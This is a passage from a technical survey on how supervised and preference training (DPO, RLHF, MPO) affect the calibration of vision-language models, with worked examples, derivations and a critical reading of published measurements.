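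Suppose a model gives five answers with confidences of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and the first and third are wrong. The accuracies are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Accuracy drops from the second answer to the third, so these two merge into a block with accuracy 0.5. The fitted values are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The blocks serve as bins, so nobody has to choose them.

Subtracting scores as Siegert does then gives a miscalibration term and a discrimination term. Neither can be negative, and they combine with the uncertainty term to give exactly the Brier score. When accuracy rises with confidence across groups, they equal Murphy's reliability and resolution terms. They differ when accuracy falls as confidence rises. If the easy group had the lower confidence, CORP would merge everything into one block at 0.81 and the discrimination term would be zero, which suits users who expect higher confidence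 to mean a better answer.

CORP still has the small-sample problem. Five answers are too few to justify fitted probabilities of 0 and 1, and the highest of Foulley's three reliability terms, 0.0116, came from isotonic regression. CORP makes two studies comparable because neither has to choose a number of bins, but it still needs consistency bands and a reasonable number of answers. It can also change AUROC slightly because it merges groups, unlike a strictly increasing correction.

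### Comparing Brier scores when accuracy has changed

Zhu and Ebert note that the uncertainty term has nothing to do with the quality of a forecast. That is true for rain, which falls regardless of the forecast, but not for a VLM whose confidence refers to its own answers. Training changes which answers the model gives, so it changes both accuracy and the uncertainty term.

Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.81, perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.125 before preference training. Afterwards its accuracy is 0.90 and it reports 0.97 confidence for every answer. The uncertainty term falls from 0.154 to 0.090, the reliability term rises from zero to 0.005, and the resolution term falls from 0.029 to zero. The Brier score improves by about a quarter, to 0.095, even though the model is now overconfident and its confidence no longer indicates which answers are doubtful. The skill score does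 reflect this loss, falling from 0.19 to −0.05. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to report the three terms separately, or at least give accuracy next to each Brier score.

Multiple-choice questions can also be scored with Brier's original sum, which uses the probability the model gave to every option, not only the one it chose. Each event, such as "option A is correct", then depends only on the answer key. With four options that are correct equally often, the uncertainty term is 0.75 on Brier's scale for every model and every checkpoint. The uncertainty term is also independent of the model for yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. A gain in accuracy then shows up as higher resolution instead of lower uncertainty. This version therefore measures how much the model's probabilities reveal about the right answer, which is broader than how well the model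 can tell its own good answers from its bad ones.

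## Why preference training could raise or lower calibration

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. If 70% of the training answers for a certain kind of photograph are "dog" and 30% are "wolf", the model does best by giving "dog" a probability of 0.7. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that SFT therefore favours calibration as long as the training data represent the task. However, the model learns to match the training answers even when they are wrong. If the people who wrote them mistook huskies for wolves, a model that fits their answers perfectly will make the same mistake at the same rate.

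Direct preference optimization (DPO) also minimizes a logarithmic score, but the forecast it scores is the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes models overconfident, because widening the gap between two answers pushes the preferred one towards certainty. An example with only two possible answers shows when that conclusion holds.

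### The two-answer case

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and the model can answer only "dog" or "wolf". The reference model gives "dog" a probability $p_0$, and a share $q$ of annotators prefer "dog". Averaged over annotators, the DPO loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta\,[\log\rho(\text{dog}) - \log\rho(\text{wolf})]$$

This is the logarithmic score for an event with frequency $q$, so it is lowest when $\sigma(u) = q$. Equivalently, $u = \mathrm{logit}(q)$, where $\mathrm{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is the log-odds. With only two answers, the difference in brackets equals the change in the log-odds of "dog". The probability $p$ after training therefore satisfies

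$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \mathrm{logit}(p_0) + \frac{\mathrm{logit}(q)}{\beta}$$

For a reference probability of 0.7, the formula gives these values of $p$:

| Annotators who prefer "dog" | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 51% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.845 | 0.994 | 0.9999 |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying the reference model's probabilities by the annotators' preference rates gives $0.7 \times 0.7$ for "dog" and $0.3 \times 0.3$ for "wolf". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the trained model's probability for "dog" is 0.845. The trained model reproduces the annotators' 70% only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference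 model favours neither answer.

Whether 0.9999 is overconfident depends on where the 70% comes from. If annotators disagree about a single photograph that shows a dog, near-certainty in "dog" is an improvement. But on a photograph of a husky that only 40% of them recognize as a dog, the trained model gives 0.96 to "wolf". At $\beta = 0.1$, the annotators' log-odds count ten times as much as the reference model's, so the new confidence mostly reflects how strongly annotators agreed. If they agree as strongly when they are wrong as when they are right, resolution falls, and recalibration can't restore it.

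The 70% can also come from photographs that the model can't tell apart. Suppose 70% of a set of blurred pictures show dogs and 30% show wolves, and the reference model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 for each picture, which is perfectly calibrated. Annotators know the truth and always prefer the right answer, so "dog" is preferred in 70% of the pairs. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises the model's probability of "dog" to 0.9999 on every picture, but only 70% of them show dogs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.30.

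This happens because DPO adds the evidence in the preference pairs to a reference model that already contains it. That evidence then counts eleven times, once through the reference model and ten times through the pairs. If this happened at every confidence level, all log-odds would be multiplied by 11. This change is strictly increasing, so resolution and AUROC would stay the same, and dividing the log-odds by 11 would restore perfect calibration.

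The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit them, and only two answers. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so if the model can tell every pair apart, $q$ is 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches certainty. Developers usually stop training long before that. In *DA-DPO*, for example, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) train vision-language models (VLMs) for one pass through the data at $\beta = 0.2$. The formula therefore gives the direction in which training changes the probability, but a short run may produce only part of the predicted change.

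### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a model practically ignores the minority's preference. If 51% of people prefer one answer and training maximizes reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the trained model always gives that answer. Adding the penalty prevents this but carries over the reference model's bias. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and 70% of people prefer it, RLHF at $\beta = 1$ raises its frequency to only 2.3%.

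Such lopsided starting points seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's relative probability for the first was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect answer length is the cause, since every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Replacing the usual penalty with one that rewards varied answers reduced the divergence between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, which supports the view that the penalty was partly responsible for the mismatch.

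Matching preferences differs from calibration because a question such as which drink to suggest has no right answer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, arguing that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one answer of a pair does the same with multiple-choice options, whether or not its choice is right. The overconfidence they find in aligned text models fits this account but doesn't establish the cause, since other mechanisms also concentrate probability on one option.

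### The squeezing effect

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, even when more answers are possible. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examined what happens to the other answers. A language model computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. When a training step of size $\eta$ pushes down a rejected token with probability $p_-$, its logit falls by $\eta(1-p_-)$ and the logit of every other token $i$ rises by $\eta p_i$. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase, and the rest can lose probability after rescaling even though they were not rejected.

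Here is one such step with $\eta = 1$ on four possible answers:

| | dog | wolf | fox | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After pushing down "cat" | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down "wolf" | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

When training pushes down "cat", the probability of "dog" rises by 0.11. Less than 0.04 of that comes from "cat", and the rest comes from "wolf" and "fox". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that the other answers lose more probability when the rejected one was already unlikely. In the table, "fox" loses 28% of its probability when training rejects the unlikely "cat", compared with 20% when it rejects "wolf".

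DPO pushes the preferred and rejected answers in each pair apart with a strength proportional to $1-\sigma(u)$, which shrinks as the two separate. However, $u$ measures only the change since training began, so a rejected answer that was almost impossible from the start still gets the full push. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 280 million before the push falls to a quarter of its initial strength. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that this is a particular problem for VLMs, whose preference data often contain rejected answers that are trivially wrong. Their alternative, cooling-weighted DPO, weakens the push on rejected answers to which the model already assigns very low probability.

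Ren and Sutherland tested their account on text models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences, all of which fell during DPO. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers. An intervention also supports their account. When they trained on both the preferred and rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely, probability concentrated more slowly during the DPO that followed.

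Squeezing raises the model's confidence in the answer that had the highest probability before training, without making that answer more likely to be correct. A well-calibrated model therefore becomes overconfident, while an underconfident one may become better calibrated.

There are two reasons not to attribute all overconfidence after DPO to squeezing. First, when both answers are single tokens in the same context, raising the preferred token lowers every other logit by exactly as much as pushing down the rejected token raises it, so only the two logits in the pair change. This cancellation is inexact in a real network because its logits share parameters, but squeezing is still a weaker explanation for one-word answers than for long descriptions. Second, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that, on familiar data, raising preferred answers accounts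 for most of a DPO model's movement to its final state. Pushing down rejected answers had no clear separate effect on that data, though it did shape behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats displacement and squeezing as the same phenomenon. It helps to distinguish them, since displacement is the drop in the preferred answer's probability and squeezing concerns which answer gains probability.

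*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews a short argument that some decline in the log-probability of preferred answers may be unavoidable. If SFT has already fitted the distribution of preferred answers perfectly, no other model can give those answers a higher average log-probability, so any change that DPO makes must lower it. The average falls by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the SFT and DPO models. A small decline is harmless to calibration, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where researchers rescale the probabilities of the options to sum to one.

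The damage depends on which answers gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), probability sometimes shifted to answers that meant the opposite of the preferred ones, so models trained to refuse unsafe requests became less likely to refuse. This happened mainly when the model represented the preferred and rejected answers similarly, and filtering out such pairs prevented it.

The two descriptions in an image preference pair are often very similar, because a common way to make a pair is to insert an error into a correct description. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that lowering the probability of the rejected description also lowers the probability of the correct visual details it shares with the preferred one, and that the model then relies on what usually appears in text. In their experiments with InternVL3, DPO lowered the implied reward of preferred answers,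 and a loss that reduces the penalty on the rejected answer stopped the decline.

The argument about shared words is weaker for words that come before the first difference between two answers, because these cancel out of the DPO loss completely. In the earlier pair about a dog on a sofa, where the rejected description adds "beside a cat", the loss directly affects only whether to stop after "sofa" and how likely the added words are. The description of the dog can change only indirectly, because the same parameters produce all the words. The loss can affect shared object names more directly when the descriptions differ before mentioning them. A falling reward for preferred answers also doesn't show which other answers became more likely, so the claim that displacement leads to guessing from text needs separate evidence.

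### When the text alone separates the pair

A vision-language model can also lower the loss without using the image, by learning text patterns that mark the rejected response. For example, that response may be longer, mention an object that rarely appears in such scenes, or give an answer that is usually wrong for that question.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, describe this problem for models that read microscope slides of tissue. An example of their questions is whether a breast cancer shows necrosis (dead tissue). Ordinary DPO compares "present" and "absent" on the same slide. If one of these answers is usually right for that kind of cancer, the model can reduce its loss by favouring it on every slide. Their method, Pair-DPO, compares the same answer on two real slides with opposite findings. Write the implied reward for answer $y$ on slide $x$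 as

$$r(y, x) = \bar r(y) + \delta(y, x)$$

where $\bar r$ depends only on the question and other shared context, and $\delta$ depends on the tissue. The difference between slides A and B is then $\delta(y, x_A) - \delta(y, x_B)$. The part that the model could learn from text has dropped out, so the loss can fall only if the model uses the slides.

They also tested 17 models on 129 lymph node slides, showing each model the full slide, a blank image, or only the annotated tumour region. Most models gave the same predictions in all three conditions. This shows that VLMs can ignore images, but the models had been trained in many ways, so the result doesn't show that DPO is the cause. On a new benchmark, the model trained with Pair-DPO gained 15.29% from image evidence, compared with 2.81% for the best published model.

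Learning from text alone would harm calibration in a way that recalibration can't repair. If a model answers "no" with the same confidence whenever it is asked about necrosis, whatever the slide shows, its confidence has zero resolution on that question, meaning it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Qiu and colleagues found a related imbalance in LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They sorted held-out preference pairs into four groups by difficulty and tracked the implied rewards during DPO. Easy pairs, whose answers differ clearly, consistently had higher rewards than hard pairs, which require attention to fine detail. If the easy pairs are also the ones a model can tell apart using the text alone, DPO may increase confidence most where the model learns least about the image.

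### Why stated confidence may rise separately

Everything so far concerns token confidence. Stated confidence is part of the text, so a preference for confident wording can raise it without changing the probability the model assigns to its answer.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence. They added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than when neither had a score.

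DPO has no separate reward model, but the people or models that choose the preferred answers can still introduce the bias. Leng and colleagues also found the bias in Tulu-2-DPO-7B when they used the change in its probabilities as a reward. Ordinary preference data rarely include numerical confidence, so the bias probably generalizes from something else in the data, perhaps an assertive tone.

As expected, text models answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge stated a range of confidence scores after SFT but almost only high ones after preference training, whether by DPO or reinforcement learning. The scores became less sharp but not necessarily less calibrated, because accuracy also changed. ECE rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

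### How preference training could improve calibration

Under the two-answer formula, preference training can also improve calibration. If a reference model gives 0.7 to answers that are right 85% of the time, moving to 0.845 makes it almost perfectly calibrated on them. More importantly, pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1 is harmless when the image determines the answer. Suppose the reference model gives 0.6 to the claim that there is a cat on the sofa, whether or not there is one. If preference pairs train it to use the image and reject the claim when there is no cat, its probability can approach 1 if there is a cat and 0 if there isn't. Resolution then rises, and the model makes fewer confident false statements.

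Preference pairs that penalize unsupported claims are therefore most useful when the model can learn to recognize when the image doesn't support a claim. If it can't, because the object is too small or the image too blurred, the same pairs lead to the overconfidence in the example with dogs and wolves.

Sampling both answers from the model being trained (on-policy sampling) should also help. The model might really give these answers, so rejecting them corrects actual errors and causes less squeezing than rejecting a sentence it would never produce. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one reason on-policy training often works better. But on-policy sampling doesn't remove preference collapse, since the formula for $p$ is the same wherever the answers come from.

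Preference pairs can also directly train a model to state calibrated confidence. Leng and colleagues extended DPO with pairs that teach the model to state high confidence in preferred answers and low confidence in rejected ones. This produced lower ECE than ordinary DPO on the same data in ten of twelve tests on text models.

Such pairs still record only which stated confidence was better, not by how much. If a model's answers are right 70% of the time, stating 70% confidence gives a better average Brier score than stating 100%. But 100% has the lower squared error whenever the answer is right, so it is preferred in 70% of the individual comparisons. DPO with a small $\beta$ would then teach the model to say 100%. Comparing confidence reports over groups of similar questions, instead of one answer at a time, would avoid this.

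### Predictions that separate the explanations

Since all these mechanisms can produce overconfidence, a rise in ECE doesn't show which of them is at work. They differ in what should make the problem larger or smaller:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preference collapse | Confidence moves further towards 0 or 1 when $\beta$ is smaller, even with on-policy pairs | Same pairs, several values of $\beta$, each trained until the loss levels off |
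| Squeezing | The answer that was likeliest before training gains, while unrelated answers lose | Rejected answers that the model finds likely or unlikely |
| Likelihood displacement | The preferred answer loses probability, most of all in similar pairs | Pairs with similar or clearly different answers |
| Learning from text alone | Confidence hardly changes when the image does | Real, blank and swapped images |
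| Bias towards confident wording | Stated confidence rises more than token confidence | Identical answers with high or low stated confidence |

Developers routinely monitor the gap between preferred and rejected answers, but that gap is not enough for these comparisons. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that it can keep growing while preferred, rejected and unrelated answers all lose probability. A more informative training log would also include the log-probability of each answer and of the answer that was most probable at the start of training.

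Zhang and colleagues test a VLM by swapping one tissue slide for another with the opposite finding and looking at the cases where its answer changes. If the change has nothing to do with the finding, the model gives the right answer for each slide in 50% of those cases. Running this test before and after DPO, and recording confidence along with the answers, would show whether added confidence comes from the image. If confidence rises equally on both slides, the increase comes from the text.

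## Measurements in vision-language models before and after tuning

There is little direct evidence on how preference training changes a VLM's calibration. The clearest measurement is from one experiment on one model, where ordinary DPO roughly doubled the expected calibration error (ECE). More before-and-after measurements exist for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they help interpret that result.

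### Ordinary DPO on photo captions

Zhang and colleagues published the experiment in October 2025 as a test of cooling-weighted DPO, their variant that weakens the training signal from rejected answers that already have low probability. They used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM with 72 billion parameters, and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. They trained the model on 10,000 simple examples, once with ordinary DPO and once with their variant. They then examined its token probabilities on a fixed set of 1,000 other images. ECE was about 0.12 before ordinary DPO.

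| After training | Ordinary DPO | Cooling-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | about 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | often above 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Total variation distance from the starting model | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |
| CIDEr (similarity to human captions) | 137.2 | 142.6 |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that moved from some tokens to others. Ordinary DPO therefore moved about 45% of the probability, three times as much as the variant did. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected answers concentrates probability on the answer that was already most likely.

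### What the ECE figures imply

Squared ECE, a lower bound on the reliability term, rises from 0.014 before ordinary DPO to 0.063 afterwards. After cooling-weighted DPO, it is between 0.006 and 0.010.

The upper bound is less helpful because Zhang and colleagues don't report the largest gap in any bin. Without that figure, the reliability term could be as high as 0.12 before ordinary DPO and 0.25 afterwards. Since 0.12 is above 0.063, the lower bound after DPO, the bounds alone don't prove that the term rose. They would prove it if the largest gap before training was below 0.52, because the earlier term would then be less than $0.12 \times 0.52 = 0.062$. A larger gap would be unusual in a well-populated bin when the model's ECE is 0.12, so a rise is very likely.

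The probabilities of the most likely tokens suggest that the model became overconfident. A model with an average confidence above 0.75 can't reach an ECE of 0.25 through underconfidence alone, because its accuracy would have to exceed 100%. If average confidence was 0.80 after ordinary DPO and between 0.50 and 0.60 after the variant, and both models had the same token accuracy, the ECE figures would put that accuracy between 0.55 and 0.70. The model trained with ordinary DPO would then be overconfident by 10 to 25 percentage points. This check is rough because Zhang and colleagues give representative examples of the most likely tokens' probabilities rather than averages.

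These figures don't measure resolution, so it is unclear whether recalibration could undo the damage. Ordinary DPO may have raised all confidence values without changing their order, or it may have given easy and hard tokens nearly the same confidence.

The figures are also approximate. Zhang and colleagues introduce the rise from 0.12 to 0.25 with "e.g." and don't report the number of bins or a margin of error. A rise of 0.13 is too large to be sampling noise in a test of this size. The variant's apparent improvement on the starting model, from 0.12 to between 0.08 and 0.10, is less certain, since noise alone can produce an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 answers.

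### The starting model and the preference pairs

The comparison between ordinary DPO and the variant is fair only if both started from the same model. Zhang and colleagues write that both did, and that this model had gone through smoothed SFT, a modified form of SFT meant to prevent overconfidence. Their caption scores cast doubt on this:

| Supervised stage | Preference stage | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
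| Standard SFT | None | 136.8 |
| Standard SFT | Ordinary DPO | 137.2 |
| None | Cooling-weighted DPO | 137.6 |
| Smoothed SFT | None | 140.7 |
| Smoothed SFT | DPO with a constant weight | 141.5 |
| Smoothed SFT | Cooling-weighted DPO | 142.6 |

The second row has the same CIDEr score and the same distances from the starting model as the ordinary DPO run in the calibration experiment, but the appendix labels it as starting from standard SFT. If that run had started from the smoothed model, DPO would have lowered CIDEr from 140.7 to 137.2. Such a fall is hard to believe given the fifth row, which replaces the cooling weight with a constant. Zhang and colleagues give 0.7 and 1.0 as examples of this constant, and a value of 1.0 would make the loss identical to ordinary DPO.

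The ordinary DPO run therefore probably started from standard SFT. If so, the difference between an ECE of 0.25 and 0.08 to 0.10 reflects both the supervised stage and the preference loss. The rise from 0.12 to 0.25 would still measure the effect of DPO if the run started from the model with an ECE of 0.12, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which model that was.

Smoothed SFT is itself hard to interpret. Its loss adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss:

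$$\lambda \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; C - \mathbb{E}[-\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)]\bigr)$$

Here $y^-$ is a caption with an error, $C$ is a threshold set to 4, and $\lambda$ is a weight set to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model from lowering the probability of such captions too early. But as printed, the penalty applies when the captions are too likely, so it would lower their probability sooner. In a separate test, the smoothed model kept its probabilities more spread out than standard SFT did, so the code may differ from the formula. Standard SFT also concentrated probability quickly in that test, so preference training isn't the only stage that can make a VLM overconfident.

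The amount of training data is also uncertain. The calibration experiment used 10,000 examples, whereas the main experiment used a quarter of the COCO training data, or roughly 28,000 examples. Yet cooling-weighted DPO has identical caption scores in both, so either the scores in the calibration experiment come from the main run, or two separate runs happened to produce the same scores.

The preference pairs raise a different question. Zhang and colleagues blame overconfidence on rejected answers that are trivially wrong, and they chose simple examples to expose the problem. That choice probably makes the harm from ordinary DPO larger than it would be on typical data. But in their usual procedure, GPT-4o creates each rejected caption by changing a small detail of a correct one, such as the colour of a boy's sweater. The cooling weight for a rejected caption is

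$$w = \sigma\bigl((\bar\ell + 3)/1\bigr)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability of its tokens, and 3 and 1 are the default settings. Suppose nine of a caption's ten tokens have a probability of 0.6 and the altered word has a probability of 0.0003. The average log-probability is about −1.3, which gives a weight of 0.85. The variant would thus weaken the push on this caption by only 15%, even though the model already considers the altered word almost impossible.

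The variant could still improve calibration in another way. In ordinary DPO, the words before the first difference between two captions cancel out of the loss. With a weight of 0.85, 15% of their contribution remains, so the loss also falls when the model gives those words a higher probability. This resembles adding a little SFT on correct captions, which tends to calibrate the model to the wording in its training data. Comparing the variant with DPO plus a small SFT loss would show whether the cooling weight itself matters.

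Zhang and colleagues had a reason to want ordinary DPO to do badly, since it was the baseline for their own method. In their sensitivity tests, they tried four values for each of three settings of their method, but they didn't vary $\beta$, which strongly affects how far DPO moves probabilities. Ordinary DPO might have raised ECE less with a better choice of $\beta$.

### What counts as a correct caption token

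ECE requires a right answer for each prediction, but captions often have several right answers. Zhang and colleagues don't define correctness for a caption token. The simplest definition is that a token is correct if the model ranks it most likely and it matches the next word in a human caption, but accurate words would then often count as wrong.

Suppose 60% of people would call the animal in a certain kind of photograph a "dog" and 40% a "puppy". A model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated by this definition. If DPO raises the probability to 0.85, the gap becomes 0.25, the same as the ECE in the experiment, but both words are correct and the model hasn't become more confident in anything false. Part of the measured rise could therefore come from narrower wording, which would make captions less varied without making the model's confidence about the photograph less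 reliable.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer key defines which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested their model on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench, where its accuracy was 84.9% before any tuning, 86.2% after SFT and 84.9% after ordinary DPO. An ECE for these answers would have been much easier to interpret than one for caption tokens.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues published a version of the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, titled *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*. It repeats the calibration figures in the same words, so it is not a second measurement. An added table lists cooling-weighted DPO as having stable calibration and six other methods as lacking it, but the main text gives an ECE after training for only one of those six, ordinary DPO. The paper also notes that its analysis focuses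 on captioning-style models, and it links to code that could settle the questions about the starting model and the smoothing penalty.

### SFT in LLaVA and Qwen-VL

Measurements for SFT are better documented. In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared three VLMs from 2023 before and after instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions paired with good responses. Two are LLaVA-1.5 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their first training stage updates only the connector between the visual encoder and the language model, and the second, instruction tuning, also updates the language model. The third is Qwen-VL, whose instruction-tuned version is Qwen-VL-Chat.

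Chen and colleagues measured token confidence and reported the largest gap in any bin, which gives a tighter upper bound on the reliability term than ECE alone. Their MMBench figures are below, with the gap defined as average confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | ECE | ECE from overconfident bins | Bounds on reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, before | 0.542 | 0.448 | −0.094 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.014 to 0.040 |
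| LLaVA-7B, after | 0.741 | 0.757 | +0.016 | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.006 to 0.018 |
| LLaVA-13B, before | 0.636 | 0.423 | −0.213 | 0.235 | 0.011 | 0.055 to 0.090 |
| LLaVA-13B, after | 0.741 | 0.836 | +0.095 | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.010 to 0.039 |
| Qwen-VL, before | 0.742 | 0.604 | −0.138 | 0.137 | 0.000 | 0.019 to 0.038 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, after | 0.762 | 0.755 | −0.007 | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.006 to 0.015 |

ECE fell in all three pairs. For LLaVA-13B and Qwen-VL, the bounds before and after tuning don't overlap, so the reliability term definitely improved. For LLaVA-7B, they overlap slightly.

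LLaVA-13B's ECE improved, but the model went from underconfident by 21 points to overconfident by 9.5, and almost all of its remaining ECE comes from overconfident bins. A user who checks only low-confidence answers would have checked many correct ones before tuning, but after tuning would miss more errors than the stated probabilities imply. The part of ECE from overconfident bins also rose in the other two pairs.

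Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more sets of image questions and concluded that tuning had no consistent effect on calibration. Across all seven sets and three model pairs, ECE fell in 12 comparisons and rose in 9. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy changed far more consistently. Average confidence rose in all 21 comparisons, and by more than accuracy in 19. The models were underconfident in 19 comparisons before tuning and overconfident in 17 afterwards. ECE changed inconsistently because rising confidence first removes underconfidence, which lowers ECE, and then creates overconfidence, which raises it.

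The largest increases in ECE were on MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams. LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell slightly, from 0.238 to 0.215, while its confidence rose from 0.235 to 0.414. Its ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.202, nearly all of it due to overconfidence. ECE on MathVerse also rose in the other two pairs. Tuning apparently made the models more confident even where it didn't help them solve the problems.

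Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. All the accuracies on RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions. If 100 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.1. Changes such as LLaVA-7B's fall from 0.086 to 0.058 on this set therefore mean little. The signed gap is steadier in small samples because random errors in different bins partly cancel.

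The answer format may also contribute to underconfidence before tuning. LLaVA-13B's average confidence on MathVerse was only 0.182 before tuning. If the probabilities of five or fewer options add up to one, the largest is at least 0.20, so some probability must have gone to tokens that weren't options. A model that hasn't learned to answer with a single letter might begin with "The" instead, which would lower its measured confidence even if it strongly favored one option. SFT would then raise confidence just by teaching the answer format.

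The answer format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also asked the same questions with accurate text descriptions in place of the images. Before tuning, the LLaVA models were much more confident with the descriptions than with the images, but after tuning the difference was small. Since the answer format was the same in both conditions, tuning seems to have increased the models' confidence in visual information specifically.

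The results differ when the starting model can already follow instructions. LLaVA-13B, which was built from the text-only chat model Vicuna-13B, had a higher ECE than Vicuna-13B on four of five text-only benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, overconfidence rose from 25 points to 31. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, ECE rose on two benchmarks and fell on three. The starting models had little underconfidence left for further tuning to correct.

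None of these comparisons involves preference training, but they show why the choice of baseline matters. If DPO raised the tuned LLaVA-13B's average confidence on MMBench by another five points without changing its accuracy, ECE would rise from 0.101 to at least 0.145. DPO would still appear to improve calibration if that result were compared with the model before SFT, which had an ECE of 0.235.

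### DPO and MPO studies without calibration figures

Other studies of preference training in VLMs come close to measuring calibration. Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked VLMs questions such as which gender is more likely to do a better job in a given occupation. They list standard DPO among the methods they compared, but their main results cover only ordinary fine-tuning and DPO combined with an added penalty. The effect of DPO therefore can't be separated from that of the penalty.

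The confidence measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for two social groups and an even split. It doesn't measure calibration, which would require questions with right answers to compare the probabilities against. Ordinary fine-tuning increased the divergence in all 16 comparisons among the larger models, and DPO with the penalty reduced it below the original level in all 16. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B on one set of gender questions, the divergence was 0.116 before tuning, 0.208 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.039 after DPO with the penalty. The reduction is unsurprising because the penalty directly trains the probabilities towards an even split.

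*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine forms of DPO with SFT on two medical VLMs. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions about medical images was 38.7% originally, 41.0% after SFT and between 39.0% and 42.0% after DPO. HuatuoGPT-Vision's was 49.1% originally, 51.9% after SFT and between 49.6% and 53.2% after DPO. DPO therefore raised accuracy by at most 4.1 points over the original models. If either model was already overconfident, a rise of more than 4.1 points in its average confidence would have made it more overconfident.

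The errors that Kim and colleagues found by hand also show how much calibration depends on what counts as a correct caption. Before DPO, 90% of LLaVA-Med's captions misread the medical image to some degree. With one DPO model, severe misreadings fell to 50% of captions, but minor ones rose from 7.5% to about 30%. Confidence of 50% would therefore be calibrated for avoiding severe errors but too high for avoiding all errors, since only about 20% of captions had none. Kim and colleagues released their trained models, so other researchers could measure confidence under either definition.

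InternVL3 offers the widest range of model sizes. Zhu and colleagues tested seven sizes before and after mixed preference optimization (MPO). Their comparison includes scores on seven reasoning benchmarks but no calibration figures. One benchmark, MMMU, consists of university-level questions with images.

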